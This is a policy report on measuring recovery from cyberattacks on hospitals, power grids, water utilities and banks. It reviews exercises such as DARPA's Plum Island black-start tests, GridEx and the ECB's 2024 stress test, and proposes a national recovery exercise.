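In a hypothetical example, a hospital laboratory's minimum viable service is 120 urgent blood tests a day, and its doctors have set an impact tolerance of 24 hours. The hypothesis is that, after losing the directory and every server, the laboratory will return to that level within 24 hours. It must then stay there for the following day to confirm the result, but that day doesn't count towards the recovery time.

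The hospital runs the test at level 4. The team gets offline backups, blank servers and one spare analyser, and may not call the software vendor. The team restores the systems in a clean room, an isolated network where staff can check machines before anyone relies on them. An observer records four stages, each starting when the previous one ends.

| Stage | What the team does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
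| Identity | Rebuilds the directory and issues new passwords | 14 |
| Clean-room scanning | Searches the backups for traces of the attacker | 9 |
| Database | Restores patient records and test requests | 11 |
| Verification | Runs samples with known results and checks that each reaches the right patient | 8 |
| Total | | 42 |

Recovery takes 18 hours longer than hypothesized. If staff can do 40 urgent tests a day by hand in the meantime, the laboratory falls 80 tests short each day, or 140 over the 42 hours.

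No improvement to a single stage can meet the target. Even if the identity stage, which is the longest, took no time, the other three would still take 28 hours.

Overlapping the recovery steps would save more time. The team waited for the directory because the clean room used the hospital's own logins. If the clean room had separate accounts, with the credentials kept on paper in a safe, staff could scan the backups and restore the database while others rebuilt the directory. Scanning and restoring take 20 hours in total, and the directory is ready after 14. Verification needs both, so it would start at hour 20 and end at hour 28.

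After that change, the directory is ready six hours before the database, so rebuilding the directory faster would save no time. Scanning is the next step to shorten. If the hospital scans each backup when it makes it, the team only has to check the backup against what the investigators have learned since, which might take two hours instead of nine. The database is then ready after 13 hours and the directory after 14, so the laboratory is back after 22 hours.

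| Change | Hours to minimum service | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 0 |
| Rebuild the directory in half the time | 35 | 7 |
| Scan backups in advance | 35 | 7 |
| Separate accounts for the clean room | 28 | 14 |
| Separate accounts, and directory in half the time | 28 | 14 |
| Separate accounts, and backups scanned in advance | 22 | 20 |

Separate accounts help most and are probably also the cheapest change, but they work only if different people do the overlapping jobs. In a small IT department, the only engineer who understands the directory may also restore the databases, in which case the hospital has to train or hire someone else before it saves any time.

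The 22 hours is a calculation, so the hospital has to run the test again to check it. The margin is only two hours, so a single late decision could use it up, and one good run wouldn't prove much. The 42 hours also leave out detection and investigation, because the clock started only when the testers removed the servers. That figure looks a little optimistic compared with the baseline's typical three days for partial service.

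A second strike would make recovery take much longer. Suppose the testers declare the clean room compromised halfway through restoring the database, at hour 28.5 of the original sequence. A team with no clean copies of its earlier work has to start again and finishes after 70.5 hours. A team that saved a checked copy offline after each stage loses only the 5.5 hours it had spent on the database and finishes after 47.5. Saving copies takes few resources, so the hospital should do it even if it never tests a second strike.

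The hospital should also look at which laboratory tests it verified. Matching blood for transfusion was among the last services to return at Synnovis. A laboratory that can measure potassium but can't match blood hasn't reached a safe minimum.

### The evidence for the method

Few published studies apply chaos engineering to critical processes. One of them, *Increasing security and resilience in Cyber-Physical processes of Critical Infrastructures* (Dedousis, 2023), tested a digital twin (a computer model linked to readings from real sensors) of the part of an oil refinery that purifies liquefied petroleum gas. Dedousis ran the model for 24 simulated hours to find its normal output, then disturbed it and scored eight processes by how far the output strayed. A score of zero meant no change. One of the distillation columns had the worst score, −0.25, and the next two scores were −0.17 and −0.10.

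The ranking shows engineers which equipment to protect first, and producing it didn't require disturbing a working refinery. But the scores describe the size of a disruption, so they can't be used as recovery times. The model also covered only one unit and left out connected systems such as pipelines and the electricity grid. Dedousis knew of only one earlier use of the method on industrial systems, a 2021 study on a test installation, and thought running such experiments on working plants without disrupting them was still a major challenge.

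The evidence is better for cloud software, where the method has clearly found faults. Besides the 11 critical bugs, Netflix's automated experiments found several badly set time limits, as well as services that mattered more to the business than their owners had thought. However, Netflix engineers wrote or co-wrote most of these accounts, and the company had unusual resources. One to four engineers spent about three years building its platform, and when they first offered it to other teams, only a few used it regularly.

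Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025), in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, analysed 50 practitioner sources and found that 32 were on the websites of companies that sell tools. Owotogbe and colleagues found that academic papers mostly propose new techniques, and that few study how teams acquire the skills or manage the cost. According to *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025), earlier studies show that the method can be applied in particular systems, but not how widely independent software projects use it.

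Claims that the method helps in real incidents rest on anecdotes. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the consultant Doug Saylors describes an outage at a company that records employees' working hours. Saylors says customers that practised chaos engineering quickly found workarounds, while others had no way to pay their staff. The account includes no company names or figures. Firms that run such experiments may be better organised in general, and might have coped anyway.

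None of these works compares an organisation's recovery time in a test with its recovery time after a later attack. That comparison would be the most direct check on the method, but it would need organisations to publish their test results before they are attacked. Until some do, the strongest reason to run tests is that they reveal problems an organisation can fix. If a test shows that the only copy of a password is on a server the team has just lost, a hospital can fix that the same day, even if the test is a poor predictor of recovery from a real attack.

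## Testing power, water and other physical systems

The hospital laboratory could rebuild its systems in an isolated copy while the real ones kept serving patients. A power company can copy its computers too, but not its power stations and lines. It still needs to know whether the equipment would restart after an attack and whether staff could run it without the computers.

### Why live tests are hard

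A botched test can injure people in a plant, whereas in an office it mostly wastes time. A valve that opens at the wrong moment can release steam or chemicals, and a breaker that closes too early can electrocute someone repairing the line. Plants have separate safety controllers to prevent such accidents, but attackers target those too, as in a 2017 attack on the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025).

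Heavy equipment is also hard to replace. Manufacturers usually build large transformers and turbines to order, so a test that wrecked one could leave a town short of power for months.

Operators can't cut off customers just to run a test, either. Power companies have some flexibility, because they can choose whom to supply when capacity is short. Water companies have less flexibility. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that the water sector isn't designed to favour one customer over another, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Low pressure can also let dirty water seep into the pipes, so even a partial cut is a health risk.

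Idaho National Laboratory's *Does practice make perfect?* (2024) notes that few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems. The hardest thing to practise is a black start, which means restarting a grid from a total shutdown without outside help. Real black starts are so rare that Sobczak's *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (2018) gave the 2003 North American blackout as one of the most recent cases.

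### An attacked grid on an island

The closest thing to a full test took place on Plum Island, a government-owned island off Long Island, New York. It was part of RADICS, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA. DARPA (2015) announced the programme with the goal of restoring power within seven days of an attack that power companies couldn't recover from by themselves. The programme received about $77 million in federal funding.

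A large power station needs electricity to start, much as a car engine needs a battery. An engineer on the project told Sobczak that any generator above 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to start it. In a black start, engineers therefore begin with a diesel or gas unit that can start alone. They use it to energise a line to the next station, start that one, and continue along a route called a cranking path. Before joining two restarted areas, engineers have to match their voltage and frequency, or the surge can damage equipment.

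A team from the University of Illinois built a grid of miniature substations on the island, linked by power lines and separate from the power supply of the island's animal disease laboratory. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) reports seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020. Crews from real utilities tried to restore power while a red team attacked them.

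Reporters watched the November 2018 exercise, which divided participants into two fictional utilities. In the scenario, the grid had been down for a month, so the backup batteries at power stations and substations were flat. Utility B had orders to keep one derelict building powered whatever happened, and Utility A had to build a cranking path to help. Inflatable tube figures above the building flapped while it had electricity, which made them a good measure of service because attackers could not fake the movement by hacking.

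The crews' main problem was that they couldn't trust their screens. An attack can make a substation appear to have power when it has none, so nobody goes to restore it. Some of the 40 or 50 breakers were compromised and communicated badly, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. Utility B assumed its computers were unreliable and first restored power by sending workers to flip switches.

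The researchers also raised false alarms when they mistook normal grid activity for an attack. By the day before the exercise ended, the crews had synchronised the two grids but were struggling to keep them stable. The organisers then released a data-wiping attack that forced teams to rebuild a large part of their network settings.

Restored equipment could also be reinfected as soon as someone connected it to a part that was still infected. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020), by the chief scientist of the US electric cooperatives' association, describes a slow series of small steps, each of which the teams had to check. The association tested a sensor that checks for voltage on the far side of a breaker instead of relying on the control system's report. According to the article, the sensor had given an accurate picture in every exercise so far, although the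 association developed it and has an interest in the result. The principle is still sound, and a test observer should also take readings that don't pass through the system under attack.

DARPA's account of the programme gives no restoration times, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven-day goal is realistic. Even a fast restoration on the island would be hard to match on a larger grid, because crews energise a cranking path one substation after another. If each substation took four hours to check and energise, a path of 12 would take two days and a path of 60 would take ten, which misses the goal. Starting from several generators at once would be faster, but each would need its own crew, and crews would then have to connect the separately powered sections. The most useful number to publish would be the time per substation, with and without an active attacker.

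In earlier exercises, DARPA's researchers operated their own tools. In the last one, in October 2020, staff from utilities and the National Guard ran them, which was a better test of whether the tools would help in an emergency.

### From research to training

The Department of Energy, which had taken part in the DARPA exercises, now runs a yearly event on Plum Island called Liberty Eclipse. The first full-scale event was in 2022 (Huffman, *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island*, 2026). The 2025 event had more than 250 participants from over 20 organisations and included six scenarios (Department of Energy, *Powering Resilience*, 2025). Sector-wide exercises such as GridEx involve many more organisations but no energised equipment.

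The site now has about a dozen substations with the kinds of equipment small utilities use. NRECA's *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out-of-the-Box Cybersecurity Training for Co-ops This Fall* (2026) reports that organisers changed the attack scenario twice a day and degraded communications. Attackers range from noisy amateurs to skilled intruders who aim for a specific physical effect.

RADICS focused on restoring power after a successful attack, but Liberty Eclipse mostly trains people to notice an attack and keep the grid running through it. Teams still have to restore power to substations, but they assess themselves instead of being scored by the department. This probably makes people more open about mistakes, and the red team explains its attacks afterwards. However, the exercise is no longer designed to show how fast a grid can recover.

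Culler (2024) drew lessons from the exercise for Idaho National Laboratory, which leads the red team. In the slides for *Does practice make perfect?*, Culler reported that security staff detected intruders on the control systems but did not know what this meant for the grid or how to warn its operators. The problem seems to have persisted. An IT manager from a Utah cooperative, who took part in the exercise more recently, told NRECA that the security team saw the alert but the operators didn't know what it meant.

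In another case, participants knew that the red team had ruined a device but couldn't work out how. Culler doesn't count that as a failure, and suggests that a stuck team should ask what it would do next in a real plant. Usually, it would fit a spare. A recovery test could set a time limit for the investigation, have the team replace the device when time runs out, and record how long the replacement takes.

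The organisers gave the red team some passwords and let it plant code beforehand, so that it could carry out a full attack in a few days. Some participants thought this was cheating, and some changed the passwords without following the exercise's rules. The shortcut makes sense for training, but it means that the time from break-in to detection on the island isn't evidence of how long detection would take at a real utility. Recovery times would be less distorted, because the shortcut mainly affects how attackers get in.

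Culler also found that teams learn less if they block the red team at the first sign of trouble, and suggested measuring how many attacks they detect rather than how many they stop. The department could add a recovery measure without turning the event into a contest. Organisers already collect data to help utilities evaluate themselves, so they could log when each substation lost power and when it came back, and publish the range of outage lengths without names.

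### What CI Fortify asks for

DARPA counted about 3,200 organisations that own or operate electrical infrastructure in the US. At 20 organisations a year, Liberty Eclipse would take 160 years to train them all, so most utilities will have to run their own tests. The best starting point is CI Fortify, advice for critical infrastructure operators on surviving a crisis.

Australia published the first version in October 2025. It set a target of three months in isolation and called for complete rebuilds. CISA's version followed in May 2026 and asks for isolation lasting "weeks to months". CISA also asks operators to practise replacing equipment and switching to manual control, in case isolation fails. It has begun a pilot to assess whether individual operators could manage this, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the regional offices meant to help have lost many staff.

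The joint advice that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published with international partners in July describes six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify the critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and set a service target from their needs, for example in megawatts or in gallons of water a day.
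3. Group systems by how critical they are and how far the operator can trust them.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services, other utilities, and radio, mobile and satellite links.
5. Build points where staff can cut those connections.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The fifth step is probably the most expensive, because an operator can isolate only the systems it has already separated. If a plant and its head office share a network switch, staff can't disconnect one without affecting the other. The advice is therefore to give vital systems their own switches and servers, and backup generators that can't be controlled from a less critical network. Many companies use software to divide one physical network into virtual ones, but the advice allows this only as a stopgap, since an attacker who controls the equipment can undo the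 division.

Some operators can't isolate their systems completely because their sites are far apart or their service runs over the internet. They should use separate devices to encrypt the links they have to keep, and be able to rebuild quickly.

### Why one system at a time isn't enough

The advice is to isolate all vital systems at once in a test, because isolating them one at a time can miss problems. Suppose a water company has separate control systems for its pumps and its treatment works, and both check passwords with a server in the office. If testers cut only the pump system's link to the office, operators can still log in because the request travels through the treatment system. If testers later cut only the treatment system's link, the request travels through the pump system. Both tests succeed, but in a real attack the company would cut both links and nobody could log in.

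People can be a hidden dependency too. If the same two technicians know how to run the pumps and the treatment works by hand, each test can go well when the tests are on different days, without showing whether the technicians could run both systems at once.

Cutting everything at once would expose both problems, but staff might then face many failures without knowing which cut caused each one. Disconnecting in stages makes failures easier to trace. The joint advice gives the example of a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages as the threat grows, and it recommends deciding in advance what triggers each stage. Testers can follow the same sequence, and the last column of the table below suggests what they should look for.

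| Stage | What staff disconnect | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Jobs that only someone at home knows how to do |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | Sites that now need a person on the spot |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | Lost logins, drifting clocks, missing backups, orders on paper |
| 4 | Less important links to other organisations' OT | Data that neighbouring utilities now have to give by phone |
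| 5 | All remaining links | Whether the service stays at its target, and for how long |

### An isolation test, step by step

Suppose the water company normally supplies 100 million litres a day. Since it can't easily choose between customers, it sets a single target for everyone of 70 million litres a day that meet the usual quality standards, with enough pressure in every district.

Before the test, staff list every dependency they know of and predict what will break at each stage. They also agree on when to stop, for example if pressure in any district falls below a set limit, a water sample fails, or operators can no longer see a safety alarm.

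The company then works through the five stages. Each should last at least a day, because some failures take time to appear. A computer may accept a stored password for several days after it loses its connection to the server, so a login problem on the third day could result from a connection lost on the first. The last stage could run for 72 hours.

An observer compares the supply with the target every hour and notes each thing that breaks, how staff worked around it, and how many people that took. The observer also has to check that the plant is really isolated. The joint advice recommends regularly trying to connect in both directions and monitoring for traffic that shouldn't be there. If a forgotten modem is still sending data to the plant, the test is easier than a real crisis would be.

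Reconnection needs to be timed separately. Isolated systems miss security updates, and staff who carry data in on USB sticks may bring in malware. The scanners that check those sticks may also be out of date. Because attackers exploit new flaws within days, the company would have to install three months of updates before reconnecting. A week-long test can't reproduce that backlog, but engineers can time the same updates on spare equipment.

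The record of what broke can also show how much the company still doesn't know. Suppose staff listed 30 dependencies beforehand and the test revealed 12, of which 9 were on the list. The list contained 9 of the 12, or three quarters, so it probably contains about three quarters of all the dependencies there are:

estimated total = 30 × 12 ÷ 9 = 40

The company now knows of 33 dependencies (the 30 on the list and 3 new ones), which leaves about 7 to find. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking a catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next one. The true number left to find is probably higher, because an obvious dependency is more likely both to be on the list and to break in the test. The estimate is still a better guide to when to test again than the fact that the plant kept running.

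### What remains unproven

A 72-hour test covers about 3% of three months. The Australian advice names no operator that has run in isolation for that long and gives no costs.

Staffing may be the tightest limit. A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, which is 4.2 people at 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and sickness. If isolation requires six extra posts to replace automated processes, the company needs 30 people to fill them. Over 13 weeks they would work about 13,100 hours, which would cost $655,000 at $50 an hour, excluding equipment. A small utility may not have 30 people in total, and it couldn't borrow them from a neighbour that was also isolating. In a test, the company can count the extra posts it needed and redo the calculation.

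It is also unclear how often isolation would be the right choice. It cuts off outside security monitoring and help from suppliers, and it does nothing about malware that is already inside and set to go off later. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate also asks for complete rebuilding, so a test of isolation alone covers only half of its advice.

Operators are most likely to overestimate how well they have mapped their connections. In May 2023, attackers targeted 16 Danish energy companies through a flaw in their firewalls and broke into 11 of them. According to Culler's slides, another company that attackers compromised later that month didn't know it had these firewalls, so it couldn't have included them in an isolation plan.

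### What happened in real attacks

The Danish attacks show that companies can disconnect quickly. One company cut itself off 16 minutes after the sector's security centre raised an alarm, and a second did so within two hours of an attack. A third lost remote contact with three of its sites and sent out teams to run them by hand.

Ukraine is the best-known case of manual recovery. In December 2015, attackers caused blackouts that affected more than 230,000 people, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026). Three regional utilities sent line workers to substations and restored power within hours, well inside DARPA's seven days. The attackers had also overloaded one utility's systems to stop customers from reporting outages, so the company knew less about where power was out.

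Manual switching worked because the utilities had switches that people could operate and crews who knew how. Other grids may lack one or both. A utility can check by sending crews to a sample of substations without warning, having them follow the manual procedure up to the final switch, and timing both the journey and the work. Restoring power to customers doesn't restore the operators' remote control, so a test should time the two separately.

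On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, explains that the sites kept generating power, but grid operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them. Many of the controllers still had their default passwords. The attackers logged in and either loaded corrupted software that made the controllers restart endlessly or deleted all their files. On other devices, they changed the password and network address to slow down repairs.

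Some of the control equipment was permanently damaged, according to SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*, which cites Dragos, a security company that helped with the response. Engineers can't restore such a device from a backup, so someone has to bring a replacement to the site. There seem to be no public figures for how long this took. As a rough illustration, three crews that each repair one site a day would finish 30 sites in ten days. If each site needs one controller and the supplier has only ten in stock, the crews run out after a little over three days, and the other 20 sites have to wait for the factory to make more. Operators should therefore check how many spares are available before they count repair crews. CISA's alert about the attack, reproduced in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident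 Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, tells operators to plan for equipment that no longer works.

The attackers also reached a heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that they stopped several controllers at about 7 am and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. The plant was down only briefly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

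This is a good result for simple, tested backups, but the recovery could easily have gone wrong. Maintenance was under way that day, so the plant blamed a contractor's mistake. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could have shut everything down again at any point before then. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months. The test procedure could therefore have a team keep one affected controller untouched for investigators and restore the plant with a spare.

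The attackers had reached the plant through a wind farm. Both sites had devices on a private mobile network that the regional grid operator used to communicate with them, and a fault in its setup let any device on the network contact any other. Disconnecting the plant from the internet and its office network would not have closed this route. CERT Polska found that such setups were common in Poland and believes they are widespread elsewhere. It recommends treating private mobile networks as no safer than the internet, and the joint advice recommends the same for any link that a telecoms company provides.

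### Digital twins, test ranges and live isolation

Operators can avoid much of the danger by testing on something other than the working plant. They can use a digital twin, like the refinery model described earlier, which puts no equipment at risk, or a test range, like Plum Island, which has real equipment but serves no customers.

| Method | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | Physical effects, including dangerous ones, and the best order for a restart | Connections and devices that nobody put into the model |
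| Test range | Destructive attacks on real equipment, and how security staff and operators work together | The operator's own network, sites and staffing |
| Live isolation | The operator's own dependencies and staff | Damaged equipment, and anything that takes longer than the test |

Models are most useful for questions of physics. If the control software is lost in a blackout, engineers may need weeks to build a model of tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand. Under RADICS, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a prototype that can build one in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. With such a tool, a utility could test hundreds of cranking paths in an afternoon and see which would overload a line. But a model can't reveal a link that its builders don't know about, and the Polish plant would probably have passed any simulated attack that its own staff had designed.

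Test ranges are better at showing how people react to equipment that behaves unexpectedly. Utilities can make a range more like their own systems. At Liberty Eclipse in 2023, the six utilities brought their own hardware and software settings, according to the Department of Energy's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse* (2024). They still couldn't reproduce details such as a forgotten modem, a shared switch or the night shift.

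Live isolation is the only one of these methods that can find such problems, so most operators should start with it. The early stages are cheap, and staff can reverse them in minutes. The later stages should wait until the early ones no longer reveal unexpected problems. A planned maintenance shutdown is a good time for the final stage because the plant is already off and a mistake does less harm, although a test then doesn't show whether staff could have kept the service running.

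Live isolation tests can't safely include broken equipment, but operators can test repairs on a workbench. An operator can buy one spare of each important controller, load it with corrupted software as the attackers did in Poland, and time how long a technician takes to repair or replace it. A utility with a black-start generator can practise starting it without outside power while customers stay on the normal grid. These tests don't show how long a whole region would take to recover, but they replace assumptions in the recovery plan with measured times.

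## Running sector-wide and national exercises

A water company that isolates its own plant in an exercise can't find out what would happen if its neighbours needed the same engineers on the same day. Measuring that requires many organisations to recover at once. Several large exercises bring many organisations together, but in most of them people rehearse decisions and phone calls and aren't timed restoring systems.

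| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Recovery times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx VIII, North America, 2025 | Over 370 organisations | Responded to scripted events | None measured |
| Bank of England stress tests, 2022 and 2024 | Volunteers, mostly banks | Modelled a payment failure and discussed it | None measured |
| Danish sector test, 2025 | 11 financial organisations | Worked through one long crisis, on paper and live | None measured |
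| European Central Bank stress test, 2024 | 109 banks | Answered 395 questions; 28 banks also restored systems | None published |
| CBEST, UK, 2025 | 13 assessments of financial firms | Faced hired attackers on live systems | None measured |

### GridEx

GridEx is the largest security exercise for the North American power grid. NERC, which oversees the grid's reliability, runs it every two years. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that more than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48% more than in 2023. Gas, water and telecoms companies joined in, and executives from industry and government held a tabletop exercise the next day.

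The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. In one part, drones targeted the switchyard of a nuclear power station, according to Utility Dive. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) also mentions a sporting event and military threats.

Participants stay at their own sites and respond to scripted events, called injects. Graham (2025), who runs security at a North Dakota power cooperative, explains in *GridEx VIII* that small utilities can now run a shortened version using only the ready-made injects that suit them, or just talk through a slide deck. These options probably helped to raise participation by small and medium utilities by 70%, but utilities that respond to different events can't compare their results. Graham adds that the short versions can count towards a rule that utilities test their incident response plans at least every 15 months.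 A utility can therefore meet that rule without restoring any machines.

NERC published its lessons in March 2026. The American Public Power Association (2026) lists the report's contents as the scenario, participation figures, recommendations and improvements planned for 2027, and does not mention restoration times. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces recommendations on the power needs of military sites, communication in a large emergency, and legal ways to deal with drones.

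The format could not have produced meaningful recovery times anyway, because no equipment lost power. If staff say a substation would be back in six hours, NERC learns only how long they expect recovery to take. Liberty Eclipse uses real equipment, but only about 20 organisations take part each year.

NERC could measure real recovery times in 2027 at little cost. If one in ten of the 370 organisations restored a single control-room server from an offline backup during the two-day exercise and reported how long it took, NERC would have 37 measured recoveries. Each would cover only one component, but every utility could compare its own recovery time with the others.

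### The Bank of England's tests

In a cyber stress test, a supervisor assumes that defences have failed and examines response and recovery. The Bank of England has published findings from two such tests. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a scenario in which attackers, helped by an insider, changed the payee details on retail payments at two firms at once, and the firms confirmed the attack outside business hours. The test was a desktop exercise and was not pass or fail.

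The Bank told firms to write and test tools for reconciling corrupted records before they need them, to check that their fallback payment systems have enough capacity, and to review how the industry makes urgent decisions at night. Each of these steps could shorten a real recovery, but a desktop exercise can't show by how much.

The 2024 test moved to wholesale markets, where banks and other institutions trade with one another. Volunteers modelled three versions of an attack on the data used to settle transactions, one suspected, one confirmed and one longer-lasting. Some volunteers were banks that provide the service, and others, including insurers and building societies, acted as their customers. Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025), in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, report that some participants chose to process no transactions during the disruption. Some of them feared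 a messier reconciliation later, and others thought that rules on treating customers fairly stopped them from prioritising urgent payments. The FCA has since said that prioritising payments to protect the financial system is unlikely to break those rules.

The finding most relevant to recovery time is about reconnection. Firms that suspect an attack may disconnect from shared payment systems and from each other, and they want an outsider to confirm that it is safe before they reconnect. Participants acknowledged that this could take longer than their own impact tolerances and the end-of-day deadline for payments allow. Their concern is reasonable, since Ireland's Department of Health took a month to satisfy its partners, but it is a judgement, and the letter gives no figure for the delay. Two firms could measure it by disconnecting a test system and timing the whole approval process.

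The Bank has since renamed the tests and widened them beyond payments. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the test the Bank launched in April 2026 explores the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers. The Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. It still describes the tests as exploratory and relies on voluntary participation.

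### One shared crisis in Denmark

Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026) describes a more demanding test that Denmark's central bank and financial regulator ran in 2025. It put 11 organisations, including banks, their data centres and the central securities depository, through the same scenario, in which intruders had gradually altered trading data for weeks, so the backups might be wrong too. Participants worked partly on paper, with time to think, and partly in live sessions where they had to decide together.

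They found no organisation could restore the market alone. Each held part of the correct data and had its own way of keeping business going, so they had to agree on how to compare records and when to reopen. Most contingency plans assume that other organisations are working normally, which was not the case here.

Nobody had to get a system working again, so the test could show where a joint recovery might stall but not for how long. The organisers are now helping to write a joint playbook for a breakdown in securities trading. Timing its steps on copies of the real data would help measure how long recovery might take.

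### The European Central Bank's recovery test

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, came closest to measuring recovery. Its 2024 scenario assumed that every preventive measure had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems.

All 109 banks filled in a questionnaire and sent supporting documents. The ECB also required 28 of them to run an actual recovery test and prove that it had worked. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) describes how supervisors checked the evidence. Supervisors visited the 28 banks in March and April 2024, examined internal procedures and required the banks to show that they could restore critical systems from backups. For the other 81, they relied on the banks' own statements. They also challenged doubtful data throughout the exercise.

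According to ECB (2024), banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve. The ECB urged them to make sure they could meet their own recovery objectives and to properly assess their dependence on important suppliers. The public summary doesn't give recovery times or the number of the 28 banks that met their objectives. KPMG's *Latest developments in cyber security* (2024) suggests that some banks' planned recovery times differ from what they can achieve, though KPMG sells advice on the subject and gives no figures.

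Even if the ECB published the recovery times, they would probably be shorter than in a real attack. It shared a draft scenario in July 2023 and told banks in November whether they were in the smaller group, so those banks had about four months to prepare before the visits began. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) notes that in tests of individual firms, each firm can assume the attack hit nobody else. A bank in the ECB's test could therefore assume it would not have to queue for a supplier's engineers. *Cyber resilience stress testing from a macroprudential perspective* (Vermeulen, Sydow and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervisors need a system-wide view because the effects of an attack spread between institutions.

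KPMG estimates that a typical bank spent hundreds of hours on the questionnaire. At 300 hours each, 109 banks would have spent about 4,100 working days in total. The rough estimate given earlier for rebuilding one service in an isolated copy was 50 to 200 person-days, so the same effort would be enough for between 20 and 80 full rebuilds.

Some evidence suggests that the test led banks to spend more on cybersecurity. Abidi and colleagues, some of whom work at the ECB, predicted each bank's cybersecurity spending from characteristics such as its capital, and labelled banks that had spent unusually little "laggards". After the ECB announced the test in March 2023, spending rose by about 45% on average, and by 81% more among laggards than among other banks. The extra rise was concentrated in laggards that supervisors followed up intensively. Banks were also preparing for new EU rules, which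 could have pushed laggards to catch up, but that wouldn't easily explain why closely supervised laggards responded most. Without recovery times, outsiders can't tell whether the extra spending helped any bank recover faster.

### Threat-led penetration tests

In a threat-led penetration test, a regulated firm lets hired attackers try to break into its live systems. Specialists first work out which real attackers are likely to target the firm and how they operate. The hired team then copies those methods, and afterwards the firm fixes the weaknesses the team exploited. The UK's version is CBEST, and the EU's is TIBER-EU. According to FSOR, the Danish financial sector's resilience forum, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made the TIBER-EU method mandatory for significant financial companies since January 2025. DORA requires these companies to run a test at least every three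 years, and the authorities approve its scope and issue an attestation at the end.

The Bank of England (2025) summarised 13 CBEST assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure firms. The testers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per assessment. They exploited unpatched systems, passwords that staff had left in spreadsheets and shared folders, and accounts with more access than they needed. Some helpdesks did little to check callers' identities. Monitoring was often tuned too poorly to catch an attack early, and some networks lacked barriers between critical systems.

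These findings matter for recovery because they show how far an attacker could get. If testers can find administrator passwords in a shared folder, a recovery test should start without the login directory. But the 13 assessments are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each weakness is.

Such a test can't show how long a restoration would take, because testers can't wreck a bank's live systems. The Bank's published findings reflect this. The Bank labels each finding with a code from NIST's cybersecurity framework, which has separate functions for protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. All the codes it uses fall under protecting or detecting. Its section on "remediation" is about closing security gaps rather than restoring services.

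A firm can pass a penetration test because its defenders caught the intruders, yet still need two months to rebuild after an attack they miss. A DORA attestation therefore shouldn't count as evidence of recovery capacity.

Penetration tests and recovery tests would work well together. At the end of a penetration test, the hired attackers could list every server, account and backup they could have destroyed. The firm would then rebuild those systems in an isolated copy and time how long that takes. This would replace the planners' guess about what an attacker would reach with evidence from the firm's own network.

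### A national exercise that measures recovery

A national exercise could combine real restorations, as in the ECB's test, with a shared crisis, as in the Danish test. The design below is a proposal with illustrative numbers. A country could try it first in one sector, with about a dozen operators.

#### The sample

Suppose the organisers choose 60 operators, 12 each from power, water, hospitals, telecoms and payments. They should draw them at random because volunteers are probably better prepared than the rest, although Baudino reports that the Bank of England has had no trouble finding volunteers. Operators that nobody could replace, such as the national payment system, should take part every time, and the organisers should report those operators' results separately.

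If the law doesn't oblige operators to take part, some will refuse, and the results should show how much the refusals could change the success rate. Suppose 15 of the 60 operators refuse, and 27 of the other 45 meet their recovery target. The success rate among participants is 60%, but the rate for all 60 operators could be anywhere from 45%, if every refuser would have failed, to 70%, if every one would have succeeded.

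Sixty operators are enough for a rough national figure but not for precise sector figures. If 30 of the 60 meet their target, the true national share is probably between 38% and 62%. If 6 of the 12 hospitals meet theirs, the share for all hospitals could plausibly be from 25% to 75%.

#### One shared fault

Every operator faces the same fault, so differences in their recovery times reflect how well they recover. At the start of the exercise, each loses its login directory and all the servers behind one essential service, and can't trust any backup from the last eight weeks. It then rebuilds the service on blank machines, isolated from the live system so the public isn't at risk. A power or water company would rebuild its control-room software on spare equipment while the plant runs as usual.

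Operators know which fortnight the exercise will fall in and have the blank machines ready. To limit rehearsal, the organisers could announce three possible services for each operator in advance and pick one on the day.

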